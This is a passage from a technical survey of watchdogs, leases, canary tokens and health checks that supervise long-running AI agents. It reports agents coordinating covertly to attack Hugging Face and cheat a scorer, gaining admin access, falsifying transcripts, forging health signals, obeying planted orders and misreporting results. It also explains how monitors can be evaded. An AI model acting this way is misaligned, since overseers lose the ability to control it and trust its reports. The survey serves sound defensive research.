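Wu and colleagues prove that if everything a monitor sees has the same probability distribution in attacked and harmless runs, it must raise alarms equally often in both, however capable it is. To catch 95 per cent of those attacks, it would have to flag 95 per cent of the harmless runs. Telling the two apart requires other evidence, such as a record that the harness rejected the same task yesterday.

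Their system, LoopHarness, keeps such records outside the agent and carries a risk score from one task to the next. If r_i is the strongest evidence of attack during task i, the score is

R_i = max(r_i, γ_i · R_{i−1})

Evidence includes a suspicious request from an untrusted source or an action without valid authorization. Large consequences alone don't count as evidence, because an authorized deletion may be proper. Normally γ_i is below 1, so the score fades. After certain rule violations, such as a rejected task returning without new authorization, γ_i stays at 1 and the score can no longer fall.

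In the test, γ was 0.7 and the rule blocked a sensitive task while the score was at least 0.5. Evidence worth 0.8 fades to 0.56 after one quiet task and 0.392 after two, so an attacker only has to wait for two tasks, however long the run. In 200 simulated attacks, the fading score stopped every attack when the attacker waited for one quiet task, but 97.0 per cent succeeded when the attacker waited for two. With a score that could not fall, no attack succeeded after one, two or four quiet tasks.

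In a broader test, Wu and colleagues ran 1,000 attacks of five kinds on simulated agent tasks. Attacks succeeded 0.1 per cent of the time against LoopHarness and 88.4 to 97.6 per cent against five weaker configurations. In runs without an attack, the agent completed 96.9 per cent of the target tasks with LoopHarness and 97.4 per cent with no defenses. But each kind of attack broke a rule that one LoopHarness component is meant to enforce, so the test shows that the components work as intended, not how they would handle an unfamiliar attack. The results also come from one random seed and one assignment of models.

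Wu and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the expected number of unauthorized irreversible actions in a run:

B + m − 1 + m/δ

B is the number of suspicious irreversible actions that halts the run, m is the most irreversible actions the agent can take per round, and δ is the lowest chance that a reviewing model flags a round containing an unauthorized action that the rules accept. With B = 3, m = 2 and δ = 0.5, the limit is 8, whether the run lasts 20 rounds or 20,000. If δ is 0.05, the limit rises to 44. The proof assumes a value for δ, which an operator would have to measure.

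The score keeps the highest value instead of a sum, so weak signs do not add up. Ten signs worth 0.3 leave it at 0.3, although LoopHarness does use summed risk to decide when to call a stronger reviewer. The score also cannot fall, so sensitive tasks stay blocked after a false alarm. In a test of this situation, the full completion rate was 0.0 per cent. Wu and colleagues conclude that the system needs an authenticated way to clear the score, which they did not build.

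### Canary tokens

A canary token is a random string used as a test. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes a system for long-lived agents that creates new tokens for every request and places them in a model's context. One probe tests whether the model follows instructions in the incoming text instead of its own, and another tests whether the token leaks into the output. If either detects a problem, the harness rejects the text before the main safety check begins.

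To probe for hijacking, the harness could tell a model to read an email and reply only with the string "K7QX41". If the model replies with anything else, instructions in the email may have hijacked it. The string has to be new each time, because an attacker who knew it could write an email that tells the model to include it in the reply.

In Springdrift, the probes screen incoming prompts, such as scheduled jobs and emails. An instruction on a web page that the agent opens later would presumably bypass them, so a separate check on each tool call would have to catch its effects. The probes also fail open. If the model that runs them returns an error, the harness treats the result as inconclusive and warns the operator only after three consecutive failures. Canary tokens can't detect drift or overreach, because both can happen without a planted instruction.

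Brady presents Springdrift as a case study of one deployment with one operator over 23 days, not as a benchmark. The case study illustrates how the probes work but gives little basis for estimating how many attacks they would catch.

### Baselines of normal behavior

A behavioral baseline describes healthy runs in numbers. The harness records each run's tool calls, failures, network destinations and token use, and the watchdog compares the current run with earlier ones of the same kind. For example, if healthy migration runs open an average of 12 files an hour outside the project, with a standard deviation of 4, a run that opens 60 in an hour is 12 standard deviations above the mean.

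Brady's Springdrift uses simpler rules. It flags any cycle (the processing of one input) that consumes more than three times the average number of tokens, any tool that fails more than 20 per cent of the time, and any subject area with three or more failures. Another component looks for risk scores that rise over several cycles. It can respond by tightening the safety thresholds, pausing the agent or alerting the operator, and it reloads its last seven days of observations after a restart.

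Unusual measurements can signal a problem without identifying its cause. In April 2026, a bug made Springdrift's output safety check reject every response, even single-word acknowledgments. A stress score based partly on rejections rose from 0 to 80 per cent within two cycles, although the fault was in the check, not the agent.

Baselines also produce false alarms when they track many measures. Suppose a watchdog tests 40 measures every 10 minutes, and each test has a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm. A healthy 12-hour run would set off an average of 2.9 false alarms. New behavior is also weak evidence of a problem. If none of 50 healthy runs used a certain tool, up to 6 per cent of healthy runs might still use it. Operators also have to rebuild the baseline when they change the model.

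### How many alarms are real

When hijackings are rare, most alarms are false even if the detector is good. Suppose one run in 1,000 is hijacked, and a detector catches 95 per cent of hijacked runs and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. Of 100,000 runs, 100 are hijacked and the detector catches 95. It also flags 999 of the other 99,900. Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, about 9 per cent, are real.

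In general, if p is the share of runs that are hijacked, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

In this example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to just under 0.1 per cent for half the alarms to be real. Improving detection from 95 to 100 per cent would hardly help. DriftNet has the same problem. If it caught 96.7 per cent of attacks and every honest run were as confusing as its hard negatives, only about 3 per cent of its alarms would be real, though most honest runs are presumably easier to classify.

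The answer also depends on what the agent does. If one run in ten were hijacked, perhaps because the agent reads messages from strangers who are attacking it, 91 per cent of the same detector's alarms would be real. An operator could reasonably act faster on those alarms than on alarms from an agent that reads only internal files.

A second review can remove many false alarms. If a reviewer with the same error rates examined the 1,094 flagged runs, about 90 real alarms and 10 false ones would remain, but the system would miss about five more hijackings. This calculation assumes that the second reviewer's mistakes are independent of the first's, which is unlikely if both use the same model and read the same log.

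### When the problem is a group of agents

Checks on individual agents can miss what a group is doing. In July 2026, OpenAI ran cybersecurity evaluations in which every agent was supposed to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to find out how the evaluation's automated scorer worked so that they could cheat it.

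That is an average of about 58 messages and files per agent over five days, which might not stand out in the long log of a single run. The agents had built the board on an internal server they used to install software, so contact with the server was normal too. The pattern is much clearer across runs. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and nine of 30 runs that METR sampled at random had received work that traced back to it.

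OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards to measure what the models could do, so the incident doesn't prove that monitoring each agent would have failed. One of those safeguards, auto-review, uses a second model to examine tool calls that need elevated permissions. OpenAI later ran auto-review on some of the logs and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. But an alarm about one agent's break-in doesn't show that hundreds of others are working on the same attack.

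People also missed how serious earlier alerts were. On 27 June, a security tool detected unusual network activity, and responders traced it to an evaluation whose agents were using the server as a message board. On-call staff advised that the run could continue. After the server failed on 4 July, OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator access to it, but the leaders responsible for incident response didn't realize how important the messages were. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents had a new message board the next day. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, six days before OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems.

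A watchdog for many agents needs to monitor activity across runs. It could record which agents write to each shared server or folder and which agents read what they wrote, then raise an alarm when agents with no assigned connection start exchanging data. Two agents might share a file by accident, but dozens of agents are unlikely to reply to one another by accident. The alarm should cover the whole group, since stopping one agent would leave the others able to use the shared server or folder.

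The difficulty of the tasks could also have served as a warning. OpenAI reports that 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks (22 per cent) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The September agent also looked for a way out after its search tool had failed. If a progress check shows that an agent has stalled, it therefore needs closer monitoring for overreach, even if it isn't looping.

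Monitors also depend on an accurate record. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, but OpenAI says that no attempt it observed changed the logs its own monitors read.

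## Preventing the agent from passing the check by itself

A health check fails its purpose if a faulty agent can produce the passing signal. The more often faulty agents pass, the weaker a pass is as evidence of health. Suppose one agent in ten is faulty, and healthy agents pass 99 per cent of the time. If the check only requires a status message, faulty agents may pass 95 per cent of the time, and a pass lowers the probability of a fault from 10 per cent to 9.6 per cent. If an outside program recomputes the agent's results and faulty agents pass only 10 per cent of the time, a pass lowers the probability to 1.1 per cent.

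### Mistakes, habits and forgery

An agent can pass the check by mistake. It may misread a test report and state that the tests passed, or reply "HEARTBEAT_OK" without looking at its task board. These replies don't look evasive, because the model isn't hiding anything.

An agent can also learn to send the passing signal out of habit. If a developer trains a model on long runs and gives no reward for runs that the watchdog stops, training reinforces whatever tends to come before a renewal. When renewal depends on a progress note every 10 minutes, for example, the model may learn to write frequent, optimistic notes whatever the state of the work, even with no intention to deceive. Something similar could happen within a single run if the history shows the agent which messages led to a renewal. Developers can weaken the effect by leaving check results out of both the reward and the agent's history.

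In deliberate forgery, the agent produces a false signal to keep running or because an attacker told it to. Developers have reported agents that altered their own limits or checks.

Recomputing the agent's results guards against mistakes and habits because the check no longer relies on the agent's account of its work. To prevent forgery, the designer also has to keep the agent away from the evidence, the program that reads it, and the mechanism that grants the renewal.

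### What the agent would have to control

The table lists kinds of evidence by how much a faulty agent would have to control to fake them, from least to most.

| Evidence | What the agent would have to control | What a genuine signal leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own report | Its own words | Whether any of it is true |
| A file that the agent writes | A file it already has permission to change | Whether the contents are true |
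| Logs that the harness keeps | The harness or its storage, or just its own choice of actions, since useless calls also fill a log | Whether the actions achieved anything |
| Results that an outside program recomputes | The outside program, its tests or its copy of the work | Faults that the tests don't cover |
| The answer to an unpredictable question | Something that can work out the answer in time | Whether the agent is doing its job |
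| A signature from a key the agent can't reach | The key, or the program that requests signatures | Whether the signed statement is true |

Evidence can be hard to fake and still be a poor indicator of an agent's health. A hijacked agent on an uncompromised machine could answer the question correctly, and the machine could supply a genuine signature. Recomputed results are better evidence about the agent's work, but without a signature somebody could alter them on their way to the watchdog. A good design therefore recomputes the results and signs the verdict.

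The migration example in an earlier section works this way, with an outside program that copies the repository and runs its own tests. Because this program has to execute code that the agent wrote, that code should run in a throwaway container that holds neither the signing key nor the record of leases, and a separate program should count the results.

### Question-and-answer watchdogs in cars

Some car electronics use the challenge-response method introduced earlier. Texas Instruments (2012) describes a chip that offers it alongside an ordinary windowed watchdog. In trigger mode, the processor only has to send a pulse at the right time. In question-and-answer mode, it has to return four correct answer bytes in the right order, with the last one in the second of two time windows. A correct exchange lowers a failure counter, and a wrong or late one raises it. Once the counter has reached 7,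 the next timeout resets the processor.

In a newer chip described by Texas Instruments (2020), the question is a four-bit number. The processor uses a fixed series of arithmetic operations to compute a 32-bit answer from it, then sends the answer one byte at a time. A crashed program that repeats its last answer will usually be wrong, because the question has changed. If questions came up at random, the old answer would be right one time in 16, and three times in a row one time in 4,096.

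This makes the watchdog much better at catching accidents but offers little protection against forgery. Four bits allow only 16 questions, so a table of 64 bytes could hold every answer. In the Texas Instruments (2022) design, the processor's own software can even generate the next question, although the watchdog still compares the answer with its internal copy. Texas Instruments' *Is there example code to calculate the answer-bytes for the Q&A watchdog?* gives the aim as better fault coverage, so the answers were never meant to be secret.

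Unpredictability is most useful in choosing which part of the agent's work the watchdog inspects. Suppose the migration agent has replaced 40 of its 400 files with code that compiles but does nothing. A reviewer who reads 10 files chosen at random has a 66 per cent chance of reading at least one fake. Three independent samples of 10 raise the chance to 96 per cent. This assumes that the reviewer recognizes a fake on sight and that the agent doesn't know the selection in advance, because otherwise it could do those files properly and leave the rest.

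### Timers that the program cannot extend

A conventional watchdog relies on the supervised program to reset it, so a malicious program can keep itself running forever. *The Grenade Timer* (Stajano and Anderson, 2000) considers this problem for cheap processors that run code from strangers. These processors often can't give the operating system privileges that a guest program lacks, so if the operating system can set a timer to 20 million clock cycles, the guest can set it again.

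Stajano and Anderson proposed a counter that can't be reloaded once it is running. When the count ends, the processor resets and control returns to the operating system. A guest program that finishes early can trigger the reset at once, but it can't delay it. They compare an ordinary watchdog timer to a simple checksum, which catches random transmission errors but doesn't stop an attacker from adjusting a forged message until the checksum matches. They compare their own timer to a cryptographic hash, which is designed to prevent that kind of forgery.

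The guest must also be unable to change the code that runs after the reset, or it could replace the operating system. Stajano and Anderson therefore restrict the memory the guest can reach. An agent's operator needs the same protection for the files that the harness loads when it restarts.

The grenade timer is a well-protected absolute timeout, so somebody still has to choose the length of the run in advance. *Dominance as a New Trusted Computing Primitive for the Internet of Things* (Xu, Huber et al., 2019) describes an authenticated watchdog timer, which an outside party can extend but the supervised software can't. The timer is part of CIDER, a system that lets an owner recover thousands of small devices, such as traffic sensors, after an attacker has taken full control of their software.

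When a device starts, a small protected program sets the timer to a period T, such as a day, and gives it the public key K of the owner's server, called the hub. The device's ordinary software can't undo this or do it again before the next reset. To stay running, that software has to obtain a ticket:

1. It requests a nonce from the timer. A nonce is a random number for one-time use.
2. It sends the nonce to the hub, together with a signed fingerprint of the software that the device loaded when it started.
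3. If the hub accepts the fingerprint, it returns a ticket with the nonce, a number of extra seconds and the hub's signature.
4. The software passes the ticket to the timer, which checks the nonce and the signature and extends the deadline.

If no valid ticket arrives in time, the timer resets the device, and the protected program installs approved software if necessary. The untrusted software carries the messages, but it can't avoid a reset by dropping or altering them. The hub can also issue a short-lived ticket that gives the device time to shut down cleanly.

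Xu and colleagues built the timer on a separate board with a chip that costs less than $3 in bulk. It needed only 200 lines of code, plus a cryptographic library of 3,600 lines. Fetching a ticket took about 0.6 seconds on average. Even with a timeout as short as one minute, the average slowdown on three test devices was at most 0.64 per cent.

A valid ticket doesn't prove that a device is healthy. The fingerprint covers the program that the device loaded at startup, and an attacker might take over that program later without changing it on disk. The timer guarantees that the owner can stop the device, but the hub would keep issuing tickets until somebody discovered the attack and told it to stop. Similarly, planted text on a web page can hijack an agent without changing the model or the harness, so a fingerprint of either would still match.

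Xu and colleagues also assume that nobody has compromised the hub and that an attacker can't block communication indefinitely. *Regaining Dominance in CIDER and Lazarus* (Al Atiiq and Gehrmann, 2024) disputes the claim that CIDER and its successor, Lazarus, always allow recovery. Al Atiiq and Gehrmann found that attackers can easily make devices unavailable by manipulating tickets, and that a weakness in the trusted software could let an attacker prevent recovery altogether. In their tests under network attack, Lazarus devices were available only 1.66 per cent of the time. Their own design reached 99.95 per cent, but they counted time in a minimal emergency mode as available. Similarly, if an agent's lease depends on a remote watchdog, anyone who can block the renewals can stop the agent.

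### What a valid renewal has to contain

An operator can use the same protocol for agents. The protected timer becomes a controller that can stop the agent's container, and the hub becomes a watchdog that runs the health check. For each renewal, the controller generates a nonce. The watchdog then examines the agent's work. If the agent passes, the watchdog signs a message with the fields below, and the controller verifies it and extends the deadline. If no valid message arrives before the deadline, the controller stops the container.

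| Field | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Run identifier | Using a healthy agent's renewal for another agent |
| Nonce | Replaying an old renewal, or preparing one before the check |
| Sequence number | Using the same message twice, or accepting an older message that arrives late |
| Expiry | Treating one successful check as permission to run indefinitely |
| Signature | Inventing a renewal or changing any of the other fields |

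The nonce has to be long enough that it won't recur. If an attacker has recorded a million renewals, the chance that a new 128-bit nonce matches one of the recorded nonces is about 3 in 10^33. The car chip's questions are only four bits long, so an attacker would soon record all 16.

A sequence number also stops replays, and it saves a message because the controller only has to remember the last number it accepted, not send anything first. However, a sequence number doesn't show when the sender signed the message. A sender with access to the key could sign renewals 101 to 200 while the agent was healthy and release them one at a time after it had failed. A nonce prevents this because the sender can't know the next one in advance.

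The signature offers protection only if the agent can't use the signing key. Storing the key in a file the agent can't read isn't enough if the agent can call a service that signs whatever it receives. The watchdog should sign only verdicts it has reached itself.

### Enclawed

*A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (Metere, 2026) describes Enclawed, which uses signed heartbeats and short leases to supervise AI agents that launch simulations on supercomputers. Metere works for the company that develops Enclawed, and all the results come from that company's own tests.

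A supervisor program runs beside each agent and sends a heartbeat at regular intervals, once a second in the main tests. The heartbeat contains the agent's identity, a sequence number, the time and the state of a small hardware device. The device reports its state as clean or, after tampering, as dirty. It signs each heartbeat with a key that never leaves the device.

Xu and colleagues rely on a single trusted hub, but Enclawed divides the hub's role among several coordinators that keep a shared record. With n coordinators, the number that have to agree before an agent gets a lease is

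n − ⌊(n − 1)/3⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. With four coordinators, three must agree, so an attacker who controls one can't grant a lease alone. The coordinators reject any heartbeat whose sequence number isn't higher than the last one used for that agent. In one test, an outsider replayed all 623 heartbeats on record, and none of them renewed a lease.

The supervisor calculates the end of the lease on its own clock:

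expiry = t_sent + D − m

Here t_sent is when the agent sent the heartbeat, D is the length of the lease and m is a safety margin. If the agent sent the heartbeat at 12:00:00 and received a ten-second lease one second later, a half-second margin would leave it 8.5 seconds of use. Gray and Cheriton's formula subtracts the message's travel time. Enclawed doesn't need to, because it counts the lease from t_sent, before the coordinators received the heartbeat. The lease therefore always ends for the agent before it ends for the coordinators.

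Every tenth of a second, the supervisor checks that the lease is still valid. It pauses the agent if the lease has run out and kills it if the device reports tampering or has gone missing. It also has to pause or kill every process the agent started. In an early version, the signals reached the agent but not the simulation it had launched. If the device is removed, the supervisor can't send a signed report of the removal because the signing key is on the device, so the coordinators expel the agent only after it has gone too long without a new lease.

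In the main agent test, 16 agents each used Gemma 4, a small open model with 8 billion parameters, to run a simulation. The researchers shut down two of the four coordinators, which left too few to renew any lease. All 16 agents paused 7.8 to 7.9 seconds later, when their ten-second leases ran out. The delay was under ten seconds presumably because each lease had started when its heartbeat was sent, before the shutdown. No agent sent a request to the model while all of them were paused. They resumed about two seconds after the coordinators restarted, and all 16 later exited on their own.

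In another test, the researchers simulated removing one agent's device. Its simulation was gone within 58 milliseconds, and the other 15 agents kept running.

These results show that the leases work as designed when the coordinators fail. However, all the coordinators and agents ran on one computer, so the test provides little evidence about how the system handles slow networks or a break-in on one of several machines. The company also kept the agents' keys in software because it hadn't yet attached the hardware device, so anyone who took over that computer could have used them. Later tests with the real device used ordinary simulations without agents.

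The device was also slow, taking 45 to 50 milliseconds per signature. When the company tried to run the agents with it, about 28 processes needed new leases at once. Signing for all of them would have taken about 1.3 seconds, but the system drops requests that wait longer than one second, so eight healthy processes paused for about a second. Metere expects each machine in a real cluster to have its own device.

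A more basic limit is that the supervisor runs under the same user account as the job. A process with that account's full powers can stop the supervisor, and the agent would then keep running without a lease. The coordinators would eventually remove the agent from their list without stopping its process. Operators can run the supervisor under a separate account, but this requires administrator privileges that Enclawed otherwise avoids. As with any lease, outside services can also refuse the agent's requests once the lease expires.

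### Valid signatures on wrong results

The most useful finding is about what the signed heartbeats didn't reveal. Each agent had to measure the pressure of a simulated fluid at its own assigned temperature and report both numbers. Metere ran the test three times with different instructions.

| Form of the instructions | Agents that ran their assigned temperature | Agents that reported a result | Correct results | Forbidden launches refused |
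|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settings described in prose | 4 of 16 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Exact command with long file paths | 12 of 16 | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Exact command with short file paths | 15 of 16 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

In the prose version, 12 of the 16 agents left out the option that sets the temperature, so the program used its default values. Metere writes that these agents then reported the results under their assigned temperatures, as if they had done the measurement. That can't be true of all 12, because only eight agents reported any result. None of the eight results was correct. The security checks worked as designed throughout, since every agent had permission to run the program and the program ran.

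The other versions produced different mistakes. One agent reported a pressure of 2,606 where its simulation log gave 1.395, because it had added up the readings instead of averaging them. Another reported zero instead of 8.361. Both answers had the required format. Metere found the errors only by recalculating each pressure from the simulation logs.

A larger model would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but a signature wouldn't reveal the remaining ones. The signature shows only who sent a heartbeat and that the device reports that it hasn't been compromised, not whether the work is right.

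The heartbeats didn't reveal hijacking either. In the version with short file paths, four agents received planted orders, two in notes they had to read and two directly in their instructions. Three obeyed and tried to launch forbidden jobs, including one that would have archived the user's home directory. All three kept their leases throughout. A separate gate, which compares each launch command with a written policy, stopped the jobs. Over five runs, the gate blocked all 24 launches that the planted orders called for and allowed all 108 others.

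For simulations that matter, Metere advises operators to fix the input settings themselves, run the job under an account the agent can't use, recompute every result from the program's own output, and independently verify any number that feeds into a decision. In this test, a health check of a few lines of code could have compared the temperature in each simulation log with the assigned one, but someone would have had to think of writing it.

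### A second model as the checker

A second model might detect a missing temperature option even if nobody wrote a rule for it, but it may share the agent's errors. If both models misinterpret an ambiguous instruction in the same way, the second model will approve the mistake.

Suppose an agent produces 100 wrong results. If a checker's errors are independent of the agent's and it misses 20 per cent of them, 20 get through. If the checker shares the agent's misunderstanding in half the cases, it misses all 50 of those and 20 per cent of the other 50, so 60 get through. Using a different model for the checker may reduce this overlap. Giving the checker the original assignment and the raw results, but not the agent's explanation, should also help, because the explanation might repeat the misunderstanding persuasively.

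Metere rejects model-based checkers for decisions about launches because an auditor can't reliably reproduce a model's decision afterwards, and because text that hijacked the agent might also work on the checker. Enclawed's gate always gives the same answer for the same policy and command, and it refuses any command it can't fully interpret. Metere argues against model-based checkers without giving data on how often a second model shares the first one's errors.

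But deterministic checks detect fewer problems. Enclawed's gate allowed every launch that produced a wrong pressure, because each one complied with the policy. A fixed rule also can't determine whether six hours of work on a formatting tool still serve a request to migrate a website.

Deterministic checks and review by a second model work well together if the second model can refuse a renewal but can't grant one by itself. The watchdog first applies the deterministic checks, such as whether tests pass and whether the agent has contacted only permitted network destinations. If the agent passes, the second model reads a sample of its work and can refuse the renewal. Even if an attacker persuades the second model to approve everything, the agent still has to pass the deterministic checks. Using both kinds of check causes more false alarms. If each wrongly fails 0.5 per cent of healthy agents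 and their errors are independent, together they fail about 1 per cent.

### Renewing permission for an agent that has changed

An agent can also change during a long run, so the agent asking for a renewal may differ from the one its owner authorized. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that has permission to diagnose a failed test. The agent stores untrusted tool output as a rule for later use, replaces a local test routine with one that uses the network, and hands the next stage to a subagent that releases software. If the original permission simply continues, it applies to the changed agent and to the subagent.

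Under one proposal, a grant of permission would fix three things at the start. The ceiling is the set of effects that the agent may ever have under the grant. The active permissions are the part of the ceiling that the agent can currently use. The transition envelope lists the kinds of change that can occur without suspending the grant. If any other kind of change occurs, the monitor suspends the grant before the agent's next protected action, even if that action would have been within the ceiling.

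| What changes | Example | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| Control state | A new model, instruction or stored rule | Examine the agent again |
| Capability | A new tool, login or network connection | Recalculate the active permissions |
| Delegation | A new subagent | Give it only what its part of the task needs |
| Task phase | Moving from testing to deployment | Require an explicit decision to enter the phase |
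| Trust context | Text from a web page becomes part of the agent's memory | Record where it came from and review it before high-impact actions |
| Enforcement | A change to the sandbox, the logs or the approval rules | Stop, and let only an outside authority make the change |

An agent that moves from testing to deployment uses the same model and tools, but its next mistake could affect customers. A check that only compares software fingerprints would miss this change in task phase. Suspending the grant after every change would also be impractical, because an agent's memory changes constantly.

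Within the ceiling, the agent can earn or lose permissions. If P′ is the set of permissions that the system proposes at some point, the active set becomes

P = P′ ∩ B

so anything outside B drops out. Suppose B allows the agent to edit code, run tests and upload to a test server. At first it may only edit and run tests. Once the tests pass, the watchdog could also let it upload to the test server. However many tests pass, the agent can't get access to the live website, because that would require a new grant from the owner.

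Zhang and Zhang prove that no protected effect can fall outside the ceiling if the monitor covers every such effect, each approved request accurately bounds what the action will do, subagents stay within the same limits, and the agent can't alter the monitor. They also show that evidence the agent can produce itself doesn't tighten this guarantee. For example, a hijacked agent that can edit the tests can make them pass and gain access to the test server. The owner therefore has to assume that an attacker could use everything in B. A tighter guarantee needs evidence from outside the agent's control, such as an independent evaluator's result or a person's approval.

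The paper is a formal analysis without measurements, so it doesn't show how often agents change in ways that matter or how many harmless changes would interrupt the work. The ceiling B is also difficult to choose, because a high one protects little and a low one keeps stopping useful work.

Enclawed has a simpler version of the idea. It cancels every lease when a participant joins, the coordinators expel one, or an administrator changes the rules. Each agent then needs a new lease based on a fresh heartbeat. But Enclawed doesn't track changes to an agent's memory or instructions, where a hijacking usually begins. A watchdog could detect some of these changes by storing a fingerprint of the agent's instructions, tool list and saved rules at each renewal, and requesting a review when one of them changes in a way the grant doesn't allow.

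## Setting the interval and threshold without killing healthy agents

Even a health check that nobody can forge needs an interval, which sets how often it runs, and a threshold, which sets how many failures in a row stop the agent. Shorter intervals and lower thresholds catch faults sooner but kill more healthy agents. You can rule out many bad combinations with simple arithmetic, although some inputs, such as how often agents go wrong, are usually guesses.

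### How long a fault can last

Let P be the interval between the starts of two checks, k the number of consecutive failures required, d the time one check takes, and e the time from the decision to stop the agent until it can no longer act. The worst moment for a fault to begin is just after a check has copied the agent's work. That check still passes. The next k checks fail, and the last of them starts kP after the fault began. If every check after the fault fails, the worst-case detection delay is

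kP + d + e

If a one-minute check runs every 10 minutes, the watchdog needs two failures to act, and enforcement takes 35 seconds (the figure reported for OpenAI's Control Room), a fault can last up to 21 minutes 35 seconds. A fault that begins at a random moment lasts half an interval less on average, or 16 minutes 35 seconds.

Shortening P doesn't help much if e is large. In OpenAI's September incident, the alert came after 12 minutes and the run continued for another 2 hours 32 minutes.

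A check that sometimes misses the fault makes the delay longer. If each check catches it with probability q, independently of the others, the average number of checks until k consecutive failures is

(1 − q^k) / (q^k · (1 − q))

For k = 2, the average number of checks needed is 2.8 when q is 0.8 and 6 when q is 0.5. The average delay rises from under 17 minutes to about 25 minutes in the first case and 57 minutes in the second. One mistaken pass resets the count, so a rule that requires consecutive failures works better with a check that rarely misses, such as a test of whether the process responds, than with a second model's opinion.

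### False kills over a whole day

A check every 10 minutes runs 144 times a day, so even a small error rate adds up. If a healthy agent has a 0.5 per cent chance of failing each check and one failure is enough to stop it, the chance that it dies within a day is

1 − (1 − 0.005)^144 ≈ 51 per cent

To bring that down to 1 per cent, the operator would need a false-failure rate of about 0.007 per cent.

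Requiring two failures in a row cuts the chance of a false kill to about 143 × 0.005², or 0.4 per cent a day, if errors are independent. But whatever caused the first false failure, such as a congested model server, may well still be there 10 minutes later. If half of all false failures repeat at the next check, each check has a 0.25 per cent chance of starting two false failures in a row, and the watchdog still kills about 30 per cent of healthy agents each day.

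| Failures required | False kills per day, independent errors | False kills per day, half of failures repeat | Worst-case detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 51% | 11 min 35 s |
| 2 | 0.4% | 30% | 21 min 35 s |
| 3 | 0.002% | 16% | 31 min 35 s |

When half of the failures repeat, requiring one more failure in a row before a kill only roughly halves the number of false kills. Getting below 1 per cent would take eight failures in a row, with a worst-case delay of over 81 minutes.

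The OmegaGen tests suggest that real errors are far from independent. Under heavy load, about 1 per cent of checks raised false alarms. With a second test, the rate fell to as much as 0.07 per cent, whereas independent errors would have given 0.01 per cent.

The second check often works better if it differs from the first. If a request to the agent's container times out, the watchdog could next read the repository directly, which doesn't depend on the container. A different check also needn't wait a full interval. Running it one minute after the first failure reduces the worst-case delay in the example to 13 minutes 35 seconds. Repeating the same request that soon would be a mistake, because the congestion that delayed the first request would probably delay the second.

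### The interval that costs least

In *Optimum Checking Procedures* (1963), Barlow, Hunter and Proschan studied how often to check equipment whose failures only an inspection can reveal. The interval has to balance the cost of checking against the cost of undetected failures.

Suppose each check costs c, faults occur at an average rate of λ per hour, and each undetected hour of a fault costs L. Checking every P hours costs c/P per hour. A fault goes undetected for P/2 hours on average, so undetected faults cost λLP/2 per hour. The total is

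c/P + λLP/2

Setting its derivative, −c/P² + λL/2, to zero gives the interval with the lowest total:

P* = √(2c / (λL))

At this interval, checking and undetected faults cost the same amount.

If an agent gets stuck in a loop once in 100 hours and then wastes $20 an hour, and each check costs $0.10, the best interval is √(0.2 / 0.2) hours, or one hour, and the total cost is $0.20 an hour. If an attacker instead hijacks the agent once in 10,000 hours and does $50,000 of damage an hour, the best interval is √(0.2 / 5) hours, or 12 minutes, and the total cost is $1 an hour. The hijacking is a hundred times rarer but needs checks five times as often. If the same check catches both faults, their λL values add up and the interval becomes 11.8 minutes, so the hijacking risk almost entirely determines the schedule.

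The best interval between checks is proportional to the square root of the resources each check uses. A heartbeat that uses a thousandth of the resources of these checks would be worth sending about 32 times as often, if it could detect the same faults. This is a reason to run several kinds of check on separate schedules.

*Inspection Policies*, a textbook chapter on maintenance, gives the exact condition for a constant fault rate, of which the square root is an approximation:

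e^(λP) − (1 + λP) = λc/L

In the looping example, the exact answer is 59.9 minutes, and the approximation gives 60. The approximation is good as long as faults are much rarer than checks.

Errors in the inputs matter more, but their effect is still modest. An operator who underestimates the fault rate by a factor of four will check half as often as is ideal, which raises the total overhead to 25 per cent above the minimum.

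The assumptions are a bigger problem. The journal article *Inspection Policies* (Kaio and Osaki, 1988) restates the original model, in which only inspection reveals a failure, and each inspection is perfect, takes no time and does the equipment no harm. The square-root formula also requires a constant fault rate and a loss that grows steadily with time. A hijacked agent that deletes a database in two minutes violates the last assumption, because most of the damage comes at once.

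If the watchdog needs k failed checks instead of one before it acts, a fault lasts (k − ½)P on average, ignoring d and e, and the best interval shrinks by a factor of √(2k − 1). With k = 2, the one-hour interval becomes 35 minutes and the 12-minute interval becomes 7 minutes.

False kills raise the cost of checking. If the agent is stopped after one failed check, and a healthy agent fails a share a of its checks, then each check costs c + aK on average, where K is the value of the work a false kill destroys. In the looping example, a false-failure rate of 0.5 per cent and $200 of lost work raise the cost of a check from $0.10 to $1.10, and the best interval grows from one hour to about 3 hours 20 minutes. The operator would gain more from making the check more accurate than from making it cheaper. Saving the agent's work often would also help by lowering K.

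Kaio and Osaki found that when checks can miss faults, the first interval should be longer than the rest, which should be equal. The equipment is known to work at the start, but after a passed check it may still have a fault that the check missed. In one of their examples, where each check misses 10 per cent of faults and there are no false alarms, the first interval is 15.1 time units and the rest are 13.4. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* gives an exact solution for checks that are both unreliable and slow.

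The fault rate may also rise during a run. In the DeLoop study, looping actions made up a larger share of later steps than of early ones. The textbook chapter gives an example where the fault rate grows in proportion to age. The first check comes after about 206 time units, the second 102 later, and the fourteenth only 47 after the thirteenth. If a long-running agent becomes less reliable in the same way, a fixed interval checks it too often early in the run and too rarely later.

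### What continuous monitoring costs

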